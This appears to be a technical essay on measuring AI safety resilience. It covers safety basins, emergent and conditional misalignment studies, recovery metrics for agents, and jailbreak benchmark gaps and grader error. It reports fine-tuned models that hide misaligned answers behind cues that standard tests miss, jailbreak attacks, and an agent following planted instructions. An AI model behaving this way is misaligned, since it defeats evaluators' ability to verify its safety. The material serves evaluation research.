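Researchers nevertheless speak of a "safety basin". *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports one in the space of a model's weights, with a similar shape under a different method of grading answers and a different set of prompts. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of changes to the weights, within fixed limits and along random directions, that keep the success rate of attacks below a chosen level. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety collapses almost in a single step when the weights cross the basin's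 edge. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a size for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight.

These measurements do identify a region and its edge, and "threshold" is a reasonable term for the edge, but "basin" is a metaphor because nothing pulls the weights back towards the middle. If training moves the weights halfway to the edge, they stay there, and the next round of training starts from that point.

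The clearest experiments on reversal concern *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples and then reversed it. After 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each, 0.1 per cent of answers counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found quick ways to realign such models.

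Even so, the GPT-4o models did not fully return to their original state. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour without removing its source.

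Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious gap. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Models could then pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. When GPT-4o was instead trained on both kinds of data at once, with 20 per cent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions and 22 per cent of the time with the cue. A tester who uses only the standard questions can therefore conclude that a model has recovered when it hasn't.

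The speed of the reversal is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, which looked like a lasting change of regime. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round misaligned the model again. The GPT-4o result used a different model and data, so it may well hold, but anyone who measures return by counting corrective examples should control for their length.

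The evidence for a threshold in this kind of training is limited. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code had learned the task and were still aligned at step 8, but were misaligned at step 40. The change between those steps could have been gradual. Rao and colleagues looked for the abrupt shift inside the network that earlier work had reported. They found a spike around step 200, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later rounds.

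Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models do have a state they tend to return to, but that it is the wrong one for safety. It is the state left by pre-training on a vast quantity of text, before developers teach the model to be helpful and safe. Ji and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training and then levelled off. The early decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. In a separate experiment, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained the versions on each other's answers. Moving a model back towards an earlier version was easier than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

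They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further. With new training, a model's fit to each body of data shifts in inverse proportion to the size of that body. If the pre-training data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a small amount of new training would disturb the safety behaviour 1,000 times as much as the behaviour learned in pre-training. The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they name as its main limitation.

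A model's weights don't move by themselves the way a stretched spring pulls back when someone lets go. The unsafe examples in the experiment also pushed the model towards unsafe answers, so part of the fall would have happened without any pull from pre-training. Training on neutral text would better separate that push from the pull. The experiments do show that undoing safety training takes less effort than doing it. In the picture of the cup, nominal behaviour would then sit partway up a slope that appears whenever someone trains the model.

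### Services and societies

A deployed service includes the people who run it. These operators can keep a copy of the model's weights and restore it exactly after a faulty update, whereas a lake's managers can't restore the lake from a copy. The speed of recovery depends on how soon the operators notice the fault and act, so a fast recovery is good evidence about them but almost none about the model. The service crosses a threshold when something happens that they can't reverse, such as a leak of customers' data or, for the grid assistant, a blackout. People maintain this kind of regime, and an auditor can test it with a drill.

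For a society, the state includes the skills people keep and the suppliers they depend on. If every dispatcher in a country used the same grid assistant and it failed in the first year, they could go back to working by hand, but after ten years without practice they might not be able to. Forestry in eastern Canada came to depend on spraying in a similar way. "Regime" is only a metaphor here until someone chooses a variable to measure, such as how many hours a region can run its grid manually, and finds the level below which the region cannot recover.

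### When the wrong state lasts

Bad states, such as a poverty trap or a turbid lake, can be highly resilient. Allen and colleagues point out that low resilience can be an advantage in a bad state because it makes a better state easier to restore.

The models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained are close to an AI counterpart, since some of their misbehaviour remained after the correction. A test that scored models only on how little they change under further training would give these models a higher score for keeping that misbehaviour.

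Being easy to change is also both an advantage and a risk. It is reassuring that a little training reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o, but worrying that the safe behaviour in the experiments by Ji and colleagues was undone just as easily. A developer would like weights that accept corrections and resist harmful changes, but a training step works the same way no matter who runs it. Unless researchers can build that asymmetry into the weights, it has to come from controlling who may train the model.

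Constancy is a poor target in conversation too. A model that ignored its users would score perfectly on Shnaidman's test, because no false claim could change its answers, but it would also ignore users who were right.

A standard therefore has to name the state that should be preserved. A clause requiring a model to "return to its previous behaviour" would protect flaws as well as safeguards. A better clause would list the dangerous requests, set the share that the model must refuse after an update, and include prompts that resemble the new training data. For an agent, the clause would also have to specify whether the state to return to is the default assistant or the assigned persona. Somebody also has to decide whose interests the chosen state serves. Allen and colleagues give the example of levees, which protect one riverside community but can make flooding worse downstream. Similarly,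 a grid assistant that kept the network stable by always cutting off the same poor district would pass a stability test.

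## Speed of return to nominal behaviour

Once a standard names the state a system should return to, a tester can time the return. Theoretical ecologists use the speed of return more than any other measure of stability, according to Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman's *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (2015).

The return rate *r* is Pimm's *k*, so a small deviation *y*₀ shrinks to *y*₀e^(−*rt*) after time *t*. The inverse of the return rate, 1/*r*, is the *characteristic time*, after which 37 per cent (1/e) of the deviation remains. The grid assistant's score was 20 points down when the meters started working again. If *r* is 0.1 per minute, the characteristic time is 10 minutes, and the gap is 7.4 points after 10 minutes, 2.7 after 20 and 0.4 after 40. In theory the gap never closes, so the tester must decide how small a gap counts as recovery. If the tester scores the advice every five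 minutes and rounds to whole points, the assistant recovers after 40 minutes. If a gap of 5 points is acceptable, it recovers after 15.

The characteristic time is easily mistaken for the time to full recovery. *Bioeconomic analysis of harvesting within a predator-prey system* (2022) models menhaden and striped bass in Chesapeake Bay, finds a return rate of 0.0768 per year, and concludes that the system would return to equilibrium after about 13 years. At that rate, 37 per cent of the deviation would remain after 13 years, and the deviation would take 39 years to shrink to 5 per cent of its initial size.

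The return rate also describes only the last part of the return. When a system has several variables, a deviation can grow before it shrinks. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) compares two-variable systems that all have a characteristic time of 1. In one system, a shock of size 1 to the first variable drives the second up to 1.25 before both decay, while in another the same shock never moves the second variable by more than 0.25. An engineer who knew only *r* would rate the two systems as equal, although the deviation in the first system could do far more damage before it decays.

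### Time, share and area

An ecologist can calculate *r* from a model's equations, but someone testing an AI system usually has only a record of its scores. From that record, the tester can work out how long recovery took, in what share of runs the system recovered, and how much performance it lost in the meantime.

Judging recovery time requires a margin around normal performance and a deadline for returning to it. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) describes how engineers who work on energy networks have set this margin as a "deviation bound". The deadline depends on who relies on the system. A coral reef may need decades to recover from a hurricane. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) notes that many researchers still call such a reef resilient, while people who live off it may want a faster recovery.

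*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from an early error without human help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists this percentage among the metrics for resilience. The denominator includes tasks in which nothing went wrong, so an agent that never makes a mistake scores zero. Suppose one agent errs in 10 of 100 tasks and recovers in 9, while another errs in 60 and recovers in 30. The first agent scores 9 per cent and the second 30 per cent, although the first recovers in 90 per cent of the tasks in which it errs and the second in only 50 per cent. Dividing by the number of tasks with errors would fix this. AlShikh and colleagues report scores of 23 to 29 per cent for four types of agent, but they drew the data from distributions they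 had chosen themselves, so the scores are not evidence about real agents.

The area between disturbed and undisturbed performance depends on both how far performance falls and how long the loss lasts. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) describes it as the combined influence of absorption and recovery, and *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) interprets it as "aggregate harm". For an exponential return, the area is *y*₀/*r*, which for the grid assistant is 200 point-minutes, counted from the moment the meters work again. An assistant that fell twice as far and recovered at twice the rate would have the same area, so the area can't replace a measure of speed.

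Some engineers use a ratio instead. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the expected one. For the same recovery, the grid assistant would score 0.965 over the first hour and 0.999 over a day. A developer who is allowed to choose the period can therefore raise the score by choosing a longer one.

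### A power-grid agent under attack

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos built recovery metrics of this kind with Article 15 of the AI Act in mind. They ran a trained agent on a simulated grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and averaged the results over 35 episodes, each covering up to four simulated weeks (8,064 five-minute steps).

The agent received false readings from one of three sources. The first was random faults, with a set chance at each step that a new reading would fail or go wrong, for half an hour on average. The second changed the readings by up to 10 per cent at every step to make the agent's best action look less attractive. The third was an attacker that had learned by trial and error when to strike and which readings to falsify.

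The learned attacker did by far the most damage. Total reward (the simulation's score for running the grid) and survival time both fell below 30 per cent of normal. If the undisturbed agent could keep a grid running for 1,000 steps, the agent under this attack would lose it before step 300. Under the mildest random faults it would last about 950. The recovery metrics look very different:

| Source of false readings | Restoration time, reward (steps) | Restoration time, grid state (steps) | Area, reward (per 1,000 steps) |
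|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | 527 | 331 | 47 |
| Random faults, 40% | 481 | 339 | 146 |
| Random faults, 60% | 411 | 321 | 55 |
| Random faults, 80% | 393 | 288 | 111 |
| Random faults, 100% | 405 | 304 | 78 |
| Small changes at every step | 467 | 452 | 10 |
| Learned attacker | 518 | 1,057 | 109 |

Measured by reward, the agent appears to recover slightly sooner from the most destructive attacker than from the mildest faults. A regulator who saw only that column would have no reason to worry about the attacker. But the grid itself takes more than three times as long to recover under the attacker as under the mildest faults. An agent can earn a normal reward on a grid that it has switched into an unusual layout, so the reward can return to normal long before the grid does.

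The right variable depends on what the operator needs. The slow return of the grid's state may not matter if any layout that delivers power will do, but it matters a great deal if an unusual layout leaves less margin for the next fault. Tjhay and colleagues compare states using cosine similarity, which has the weakness of ignoring overall scale, so a grid in which every value had doubled would count as fully restored.

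The size of a deviation is also a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. In one episode under the learned attacker, the grid's state deviated far from normal and returned in about 20 steps. After a later, smaller deviation, it took about 200 steps to return.

The formula for restoration time has a more basic problem. It measures the time from the lowest reward after the disturbance begins to the highest reward after that low point, without checking whether the system has returned to nominal behaviour. If an assistant's reward fell from 95 to 40, rose to 60 in ten minutes and stayed there, its restoration time would be ten minutes. If the reward instead returned to 95 in twenty minutes, the restoration time would be twice as long, even though the recovery was complete. The formula can also make a fast recovery look slow. An assistant that was back at 94 within ten minutes and briefly reached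 96 a day later would get a restoration time of a day. Tjhay and colleagues report the best and worst levels as well as the times, which helps a careful reader, but a pass mark based on the time alone would favour incomplete recovery.

The false readings also continued throughout each episode, so these times measure return during a disturbance, not after it has ended. This may explain why restoration time on reward falls from 527 steps to 393 as the chance of a random fault rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Frequent faults probably break one long dip into several short ones, so the shorter times are not good evidence that the agent copes better with more faults.

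Tjhay and colleagues also do not explain how an episode that ends in a blackout enters the averages. A blackout cuts off any recovery still in progress, so it can shorten the recorded times. The area has a similar weakness if they count it only over the steps that the grid survived. The figures suggest that they do, because by area, random faults at 40 per cent reduced reward more than the attacker that brought the grid down.

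### Repair times for groups of agents

Engineers who run computer networks have long tracked mean time to recovery (MTTR). *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to groups of AI agents that divide a task, where a fault is more likely to be muddled reasoning than a crashed machine. The adapted measure is the average time from when a fault is detected until the agents are working coherently again.

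Recovery time is easy to record when measured from detection, since a monitoring system can log when it raises an alarm, but this leaves out the time the fault went unnoticed. A group of agents that worked from a false premise for an hour before noticing, then corrected itself in six seconds, would have a recovery time of six seconds. The definition also rules out detection delay, yet Or lists it as a component of recovery time. A standard would have to settle when measurement starts. For safety, it should start with the fault, at least in tests where the tester introduces the fault and knows when it began.

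Or tested the measure on 200 runs of a simple simulated workflow that searched news articles. Whenever a search result matched its query too poorly, the workflow chose one of four repairs. The median recovery time was 6.2 seconds overall, and the medians for each repair ranged from 4.5 seconds for retrying a tool to 12.2 seconds for asking a human to approve. These figures mostly reflect delays that Or had programmed into the simulation, which was also designed so that every fault led to a successful repair.

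The example does show how a recovery time can mislead when it is reported without the frequency of faults. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds, and the recovery time was 6.21 seconds. The paper's formula divides the time between faults by the sum of the two, which means the system was in working order 52 per cent of the time and under repair for the other 48 per cent. In the same paper, Or concludes that the system spent roughly 8 per cent of its time on repairs, but that figure is actually a lower bound on the time in working order. A system that needs six seconds of repair after every seven seconds of work is barely usable, even though six seconds sounds quick.

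### Harm done before recovery

A fast return to nominal behaviour doesn't undo the harm done before it. In Or's example of a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a delay of even two seconds in recovering from a fault could set off a chain of collisions, though the surviving vehicles might be back in formation a moment later. Similarly, a chat model that gives one dangerous answer and refuses the next request has returned to nominal behaviour at once, but the user still has the answer.

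Some errors cause no drop in performance that a tester could time. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a model and then let it work as an agent, in over 4,300 runs. Some of these faults produced fluent, valid actions with the wrong content, such as a wrong number or an unjustified change to a transaction, while the agent otherwise behaved normally. The researchers also tested a model with one such fault on a whole benchmark. It followed malicious instructions planted in its working material 43 per cent of the time, up from 31 per cent before the fault. But it completed 58 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56 per cent before, so a tester who measured recovery by completed tasks would have seen no drop to recover from.

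One reply is to report the area between normal and actual performance over time, as well as the recovery time, since a brief but severe drop at least adds to the area. This works for harm that builds up steadily, such as the cost of slightly inefficient advice, but not for harm that a single bad moment can cause. An assistant that is 5 points below normal for 40 minutes and one that is 50 points below for 4 minutes both lose 200 point-minutes, but perhaps only the second gives advice that blacks out a city.

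A better reply is to count irreversible events separately, so that a fast recovery cannot offset them. The tester would list the events in advance (a blackout, a deleted database, a dangerous answer) and record how many trials contained one. This takes many trials, because even if none of 100 trials ends in a blackout, the true rate could be almost 3 per cent. Return speed would then be used only to compare how long systems take to stop doing harm that people can still undo.

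### Runs that never recover

An average recovery time covers only the runs in which the system recovered. Suppose an engineer tests two grid assistants ten times each. The first recovers every time, taking 40 minutes each time. The second recovers four times, taking 10 minutes each time, and causes a blackout in the other six runs. The second assistant looks four times as fast by this measure, even though it is worse.

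The median recovery time can hide differences in how often real agents recover, too. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated desktop programs or websites. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 without help. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent. When the three models worked on the same tasks, however, each had a median recovery time of two steps. Newer models may recover more often, but the median would still hide such differences.

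The simplest remedy is to count a failure to recover as an infinite recovery time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median then changes from two steps to infinity, because more than half of its errors went uncorrected. The median for the GPT-5 web agent that Duan and colleagues studied also becomes infinite, because its original value of three steps covered only the third of its errors that it corrected. A mean is useless under this rule, since a single failure makes it infinite. A median still works, but it can stay low even if 49 per cent of runs never recover, so a high percentile is more suitable for safety.

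A standard also needs to define what it means for a system to "never" recover. Duan and colleagues could only record whether an agent had recovered by the end of its run. The slowest recovery they saw took 78 steps, so some of the uncorrected errors might have been corrected later. Rubey and colleagues' agents never recovered from a fault that made the model repeat one token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its output limit. But on the benchmark that allowed several turns, the software counted a turn with this fault as no progress and ended the run, so the agent had no chance to recover. With a fixed deadline, a tester can report that a system didn't recover within an hour, for example, without claiming that it never would.

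Runs that end early also distort measures of resource use. One model's runs on that benchmark took 5.1 per cent fewer turns on average with faults than without. Inspection suggested that this was because fatal faults had ended runs early, not because the agent had become more efficient.

Reporting area also includes the failed trials, provided the tester keeps scoring after the system fails. If the second grid assistant scores zero for the hour after each blackout, it loses 5,700 point-minutes in each of those six trials, and its average loss over all ten is at least 3,420. The first assistant's average loss is about 200, so the two are now in the right order.

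A standard could also report the share of errors that an agent recovers from alongside its recovery time. This is better than reporting the time alone, but it can overstate the benefit of partial success. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60 per cent of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18 per cent when they recovered from only some, and 21 per cent when they recovered from none. The low figure for partial recovery may be partly because it requires at least two errors, which are more likely on a hard task. Even so, an agent that corrects four errors out of five can still fail because of the fifth, so a standard should count recovered runs rather than recovered errors.

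A clause for the grid assistant could meet most of these objections by setting both a percentile and a deadline. It might require that, in at least 95 of 100 trials, the score comes within 2 points of 95 no later than an hour after the readings go wrong and stays there for the next hour. It might also require that no trial ends in a blackout. Failed runs would then count against the assistant, and fast recoveries in other runs could not offset them.

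## How far performance falls under a fixed attack

Return speed applies only to systems that retain some state over time. Most published tests of AI "resilience" or "robustness" measure resistance and don't involve recovery. The tester scores a system with and without a set disturbance and reports the difference.

The method comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, corrupted photographs in 15 ways, such as adding fog or blur, each at five fixed severities. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, ranked image classifiers by their accuracy under deliberate pixel changes of limited size.

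Both designs now have successors. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six new corruptions because large training sets already contain many of the 2019 ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy over a range of attack sizes instead of at one. Much of the research has also moved to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on these models have no agreed size limit and that their success is harder to judge.

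### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the procedure. They put 1,200 prompts about twelve kinds of hazard to each system, and a language model graded every answer as acceptable or violating. They then rewrote the prompts using publicly known jailbreaks and had the same model grade the new answers. The headline figure is

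Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate in normal use − safe-answer rate under attack.

Across 39 text systems, the safe rate under attack fell by 19.8 points, from 79.89 per cent to 60.07 per cent. No system's score improved. On a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, 29 systems dropped one grade and six dropped two.

The grades are only a rough guide to how far performance falls. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system graded Good gives between 7.7 and 23.1 per cent unsafe answers. A system that went from 22 to 24 per cent would lose a grade, while one that went from 8 to 23 per cent would keep it.

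*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, covers eight systems, whose unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. This is not evidence that models have become safer since version 0.5, because the systems, prompts, attacks and grader all changed. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 result, so the average for the five larger ones must have been about zero.

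Three of those five had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in normal use. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, which would be real resistance. But they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or the grader may have failed to understand their answers. The results don't show which of these happened, so a negative gap shouldn't count in a system's favour until someone has read the answers.

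### The baseline problem

Suppose that three false readings lower one grid assistant's score from 95 to 75 and another's from 60 to 55. The second has the smaller gap, but its advice is worse in both conditions. The same thing happens in the results for version 0.5, of which these are a selection:

| Hazard | Safe in normal use (%) | Safe under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 88.13 | 65.87 | 22.26 |
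| Hate | 88.90 | 63.19 | 25.71 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92 | 58.67 | 15.25 |
| Violent crimes | 75.18 | 55.85 | 19.33 |
| Sexual content | 59.28 | 52.87 | 6.41 |
| All twelve hazards | 79.89 | 60.07 | 19.81 |

Measured by the gap between their safe rates with and without an attack, the systems were most resilient on sexual content and least resilient on hate. But under attack, sexual content had the lowest safe rate of all twelve hazards, and hate had the fourth highest. The gap for sexual content is small because over 40 per cent of the answers were already unsafe without an attack.

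A low baseline shrinks the gap in two ways. There are fewer safe answers for an attack to spoil, and more unsafe answers that it can accidentally turn into safe ones, for instance by confusing the model. Let *s* be the safe rate in normal use, *a* the share of safe answers that become unsafe under attack, and *b* the share of unsafe answers that become safe. Then

gap = *sa* − (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose *a* is 32 per cent and *b* is 28 per cent for every hazard, so that attacks work equally well on all of them. The gap would still be 25 points for hate and 8 for sexual content, which is close to the published figures. The difference between the two gaps is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards against hate are easier to break.

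Dividing the drop by the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Safe answers fell by 29 per cent for hate and 11 per cent for sexual content, so the ranking stays the same.

Version 1.0 has the same pattern. Violent crimes had the largest gap, 15.11 points, but the third-lowest unsafe rate under attack. Its baseline of 1.56 per cent represents only three unsafe answers out of 192, so a few different answers would change it noticeably. The baseline also depends on the choice of prompts, which MLCommons' staff selected partly because most systems in an earlier trial answered them safely.

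Hendrycks and Dietterich ran into an early form of this problem. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9 per cent of clean photographs, down from 43.5 per cent for the older AlexNet. Its error rate on corrupted photographs was also lower, at about 77 per cent of AlexNet's on average. But the rise in errors from clean to corrupted photographs was almost the same for both networks, so by that measure ResNet-50 was no more robust. Because they published the error rates as well as the rise, readers can see that ResNet-50 was more accurate in both conditions.

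A safety standard should also require both rates. The rate under attack is what matters to someone who could be harmed by an unsafe answer. The gap between them is more useful to the developer for deciding what to fix first. A large gap suggests working on jailbreak resistance, while a small gap with a low baseline suggests the model first needs to refuse plain requests more often.

### The mix of attacks

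The gap also depends on which attacks the tester includes. In version 0.5, all attacks counted equally, although two caused much of the drop in the safe rate and the weakest had almost no effect. All but one lowered at least one system's safe rate by more than 30 points, and all but one made at least one system safer. A different selection could therefore change both the average and the ranking of the systems.

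The version 1.0 results by category indicate roughly how large this effect is. The two most effective categories of attack produced unsafe answers 35.7 and 32.8 per cent of the time, while four others did so between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent of the time. A benchmark that used only the first two categories would report an unsafe rate of about 34 per cent, which is 23 percentage points above the baseline. Adding the other four with equal weight would lower the rate to about 20 per cent and the gap to 9 points, even though the models were the same.

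An average over attacks is also a poor guide to risk, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not a risk assessment, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. A standard that uses the gap should at least report the worst category next to the average.

### Errors by the grader

The automatic grader in version 0.5 wrongly passed 17.1 per cent of violating answers and wrongly failed 29.7 per cent of acceptable ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors distort a measured rate. If *u* is the true unsafe rate, *m* the share of violating answers that the grader misses and *f* its share of false alarms, the measured rate is

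*p* = (1 − *m*)*u* + *f*(1 − *u*).

Solving for *u* gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

*u* = (*p* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

The measured unsafe rate under attack was 39.9 per cent, which the formula corrects to about 19 per cent. In normal use the measured rate was 20.1 per cent, which the formula corrects to minus 18 per cent, an impossible result. With a false alarm rate of 29.7 per cent, even a perfectly safe set of answers would be measured as 29.7 per cent unsafe.

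The likely reason is that Goel and colleagues measured the grader's errors on answers to attacks, which are harder to judge. If the grader raises fewer false alarms on ordinary answers, part of the Resilience Gap comes from the grader. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's answers are unsafe in both conditions, and the grader's false-alarm rate rises from 10 per cent in normal use to 29.7 per cent under attack. The measured unsafe rate would rise from 17 to 35 per cent, a gap of 18 points, even though the system's safety had not changed. Finding out how much of the real gap arose this way would require testing the grader on ordinary answers too.

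The grader in version 1.0 missed 16.4 per cent of violating answers and wrongly failed 37.9 per cent of acceptable ones. These rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, because the measured unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65 per cent. The error rates come from 859 answers to 15 prompts. One person labelled most of the answers, and the sample was probably not typical.

Goel and colleagues reply that grades compare each system with a reference system under the same grader, so shared errors partly cancel. But the grader may make different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give unsafe answers half the time, and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, their measured rates of unsafe answers are 46 and 60 per cent.

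Applying the same correction for grader error to every system can make comparisons between them worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models on exam questions, using one set of grader error rates for both. In one subject, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A laboratory that wants to rank systems therefore has to check the grader against human labels for each system, with and without the attack, which adds a good deal to the cost. MLCommons describes the error rates in version 0.5 as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which would rule out using its gap as a legal pass mark.

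### One dose

Performance under a fixed attack also doesn't show how a system would perform under a stronger one. One system may lose little performance under a mild attack but most of it under a stronger one, while another declines steadily and ends up performing better. Scionis and colleagues found many such reversals among image classifiers. When they changed the size of the attack from the usual value, 17 classifiers in one ranking moved at least five places, and all ten classifiers in another moved at least two.

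A tester can increase the dose for a language model by allowing more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1 per cent chance of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one over 392 attempts. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

Testers can also vary an attack by lengthening the conversation, but both versions of the text benchmark score single answers. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74 per cent with single prompts to 24.68 per cent with conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models, but not always in the same direction, so a longer conversation may be a different kind of disturbance,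 not just a larger one. To find out how much a system can withstand, a tester has to vary the strength of the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this by estimating what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

### The case for measuring resistance

Resistance still takes the fewest resources to test of the four properties, so it is practical to test dozens of systems and repeat the test after every update.

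Fixed tests also make it harder for developers to choose conditions that flatter their own systems. In earlier work on image classifiers, researchers broke more than 50 defences that others had published. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that public leaderboards with predefined attacks made later results reliable and comparable.

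Letting outsiders repeat a test can make it less valid. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers can't train their models to pass, so only authorised reviewers can repeat the test exactly. If it published everything, any laboratory could repeat the test, but a high score might mean only that the model had been trained on the prompts.

The measure works best for comparing one system before and after a change, with the same prompts, attacks and grader. If a model's safe rate under attack falls from 80 to 65 per cent after an update, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if neither figure is exact. Comparing different developers' systems is harder, because the grader may not score them consistently.

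Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each hazard before releasing a system. A developer could meet such a limit by making the model less safe in normal use. If the safe rate for hate fell from 88.9 to 70 per cent and the rate under attack stayed at 63.2, the gap would shrink from 25.7 points to 6.8.

A better clause would specify the attacks, the number of attempts, and a minimum safe rate for each condition. It would also set a minimum share of harmless requests that the model must answer, including those written in the style of a jailbreak. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would pass with a gap of zero.

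## Size of the disturbance a system can tolerate

Testers who strengthen an attack until the system fails are measuring its tolerance. The usual picture of tolerance is the width of the cup, but a system with several variables has a different width in each direction. Researchers have found two exact ways to combine these widths into one number.

### The smallest fatal push and the share of survivable pushes

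The *worst-case distance* is the size of the smallest push that can take a system over a threshold. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) defines it as the shortest distance between the state where a system settles and the edge of its regime. The paper compares it to the highest bullet energy that a bulletproof vest will always stop.

*Basin stability* is the share of possible pushes from which the system returns. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed it partly because they saw no way to pick the one direction that matters when a system has many variables. Let ρ(*x*) be the probability density of the states in which a push could leave the system, and let χ(*x*) be 1 for states that return and 0 for the rest. Basin stability is then

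*S* = ∫χ(*x*)ρ(*x*)d*x*.

Researchers estimate *S* by simulating *T* random pushes and calculating the share after which the system returns. The standard error is √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*T*), which is below 0.023 for 500 pushes, regardless of how many variables the system has.

With only one variable, worst-case distance and basin stability tend to move together. Menck and colleagues use a simple model of the Amazon in which forest settles at a certain cover but dies out if a shock pushes it below a critical level. Suppose it settles at 80 per cent of the land and the critical level is 30 per cent. The worst-case distance is then 50 percentage points. If a shock can leave any level of cover with equal probability, basin stability is 0.7. If a drier climate raises the critical level to 60 per cent, the distance falls to 20 points and basin stability to 0.4.

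With two variables, basin stability and the worst-case distance can differ widely. For example, suppose a ball sits at the centre of a round bowl whose rim is 10 centimetres away in every direction except for a sector 3.6 degrees wide, where it is one millimetre away. If the ball moves 5 centimetres in a random direction, it stays inside the rim 99 per cent of the time, so basin stability for pushes of that size is 0.99. The worst-case distance is one millimetre, because a push of that size towards the narrow sector is enough to move the ball to the rim.

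Klinshov and colleagues found a similar disagreement in an equation engineers use to model a generator on a power grid. Whatever the driving force, the generator recovered from a larger share of backward pushes than of forward ones. Yet above a certain driving force, the smallest push it could not recover from was a backward one.

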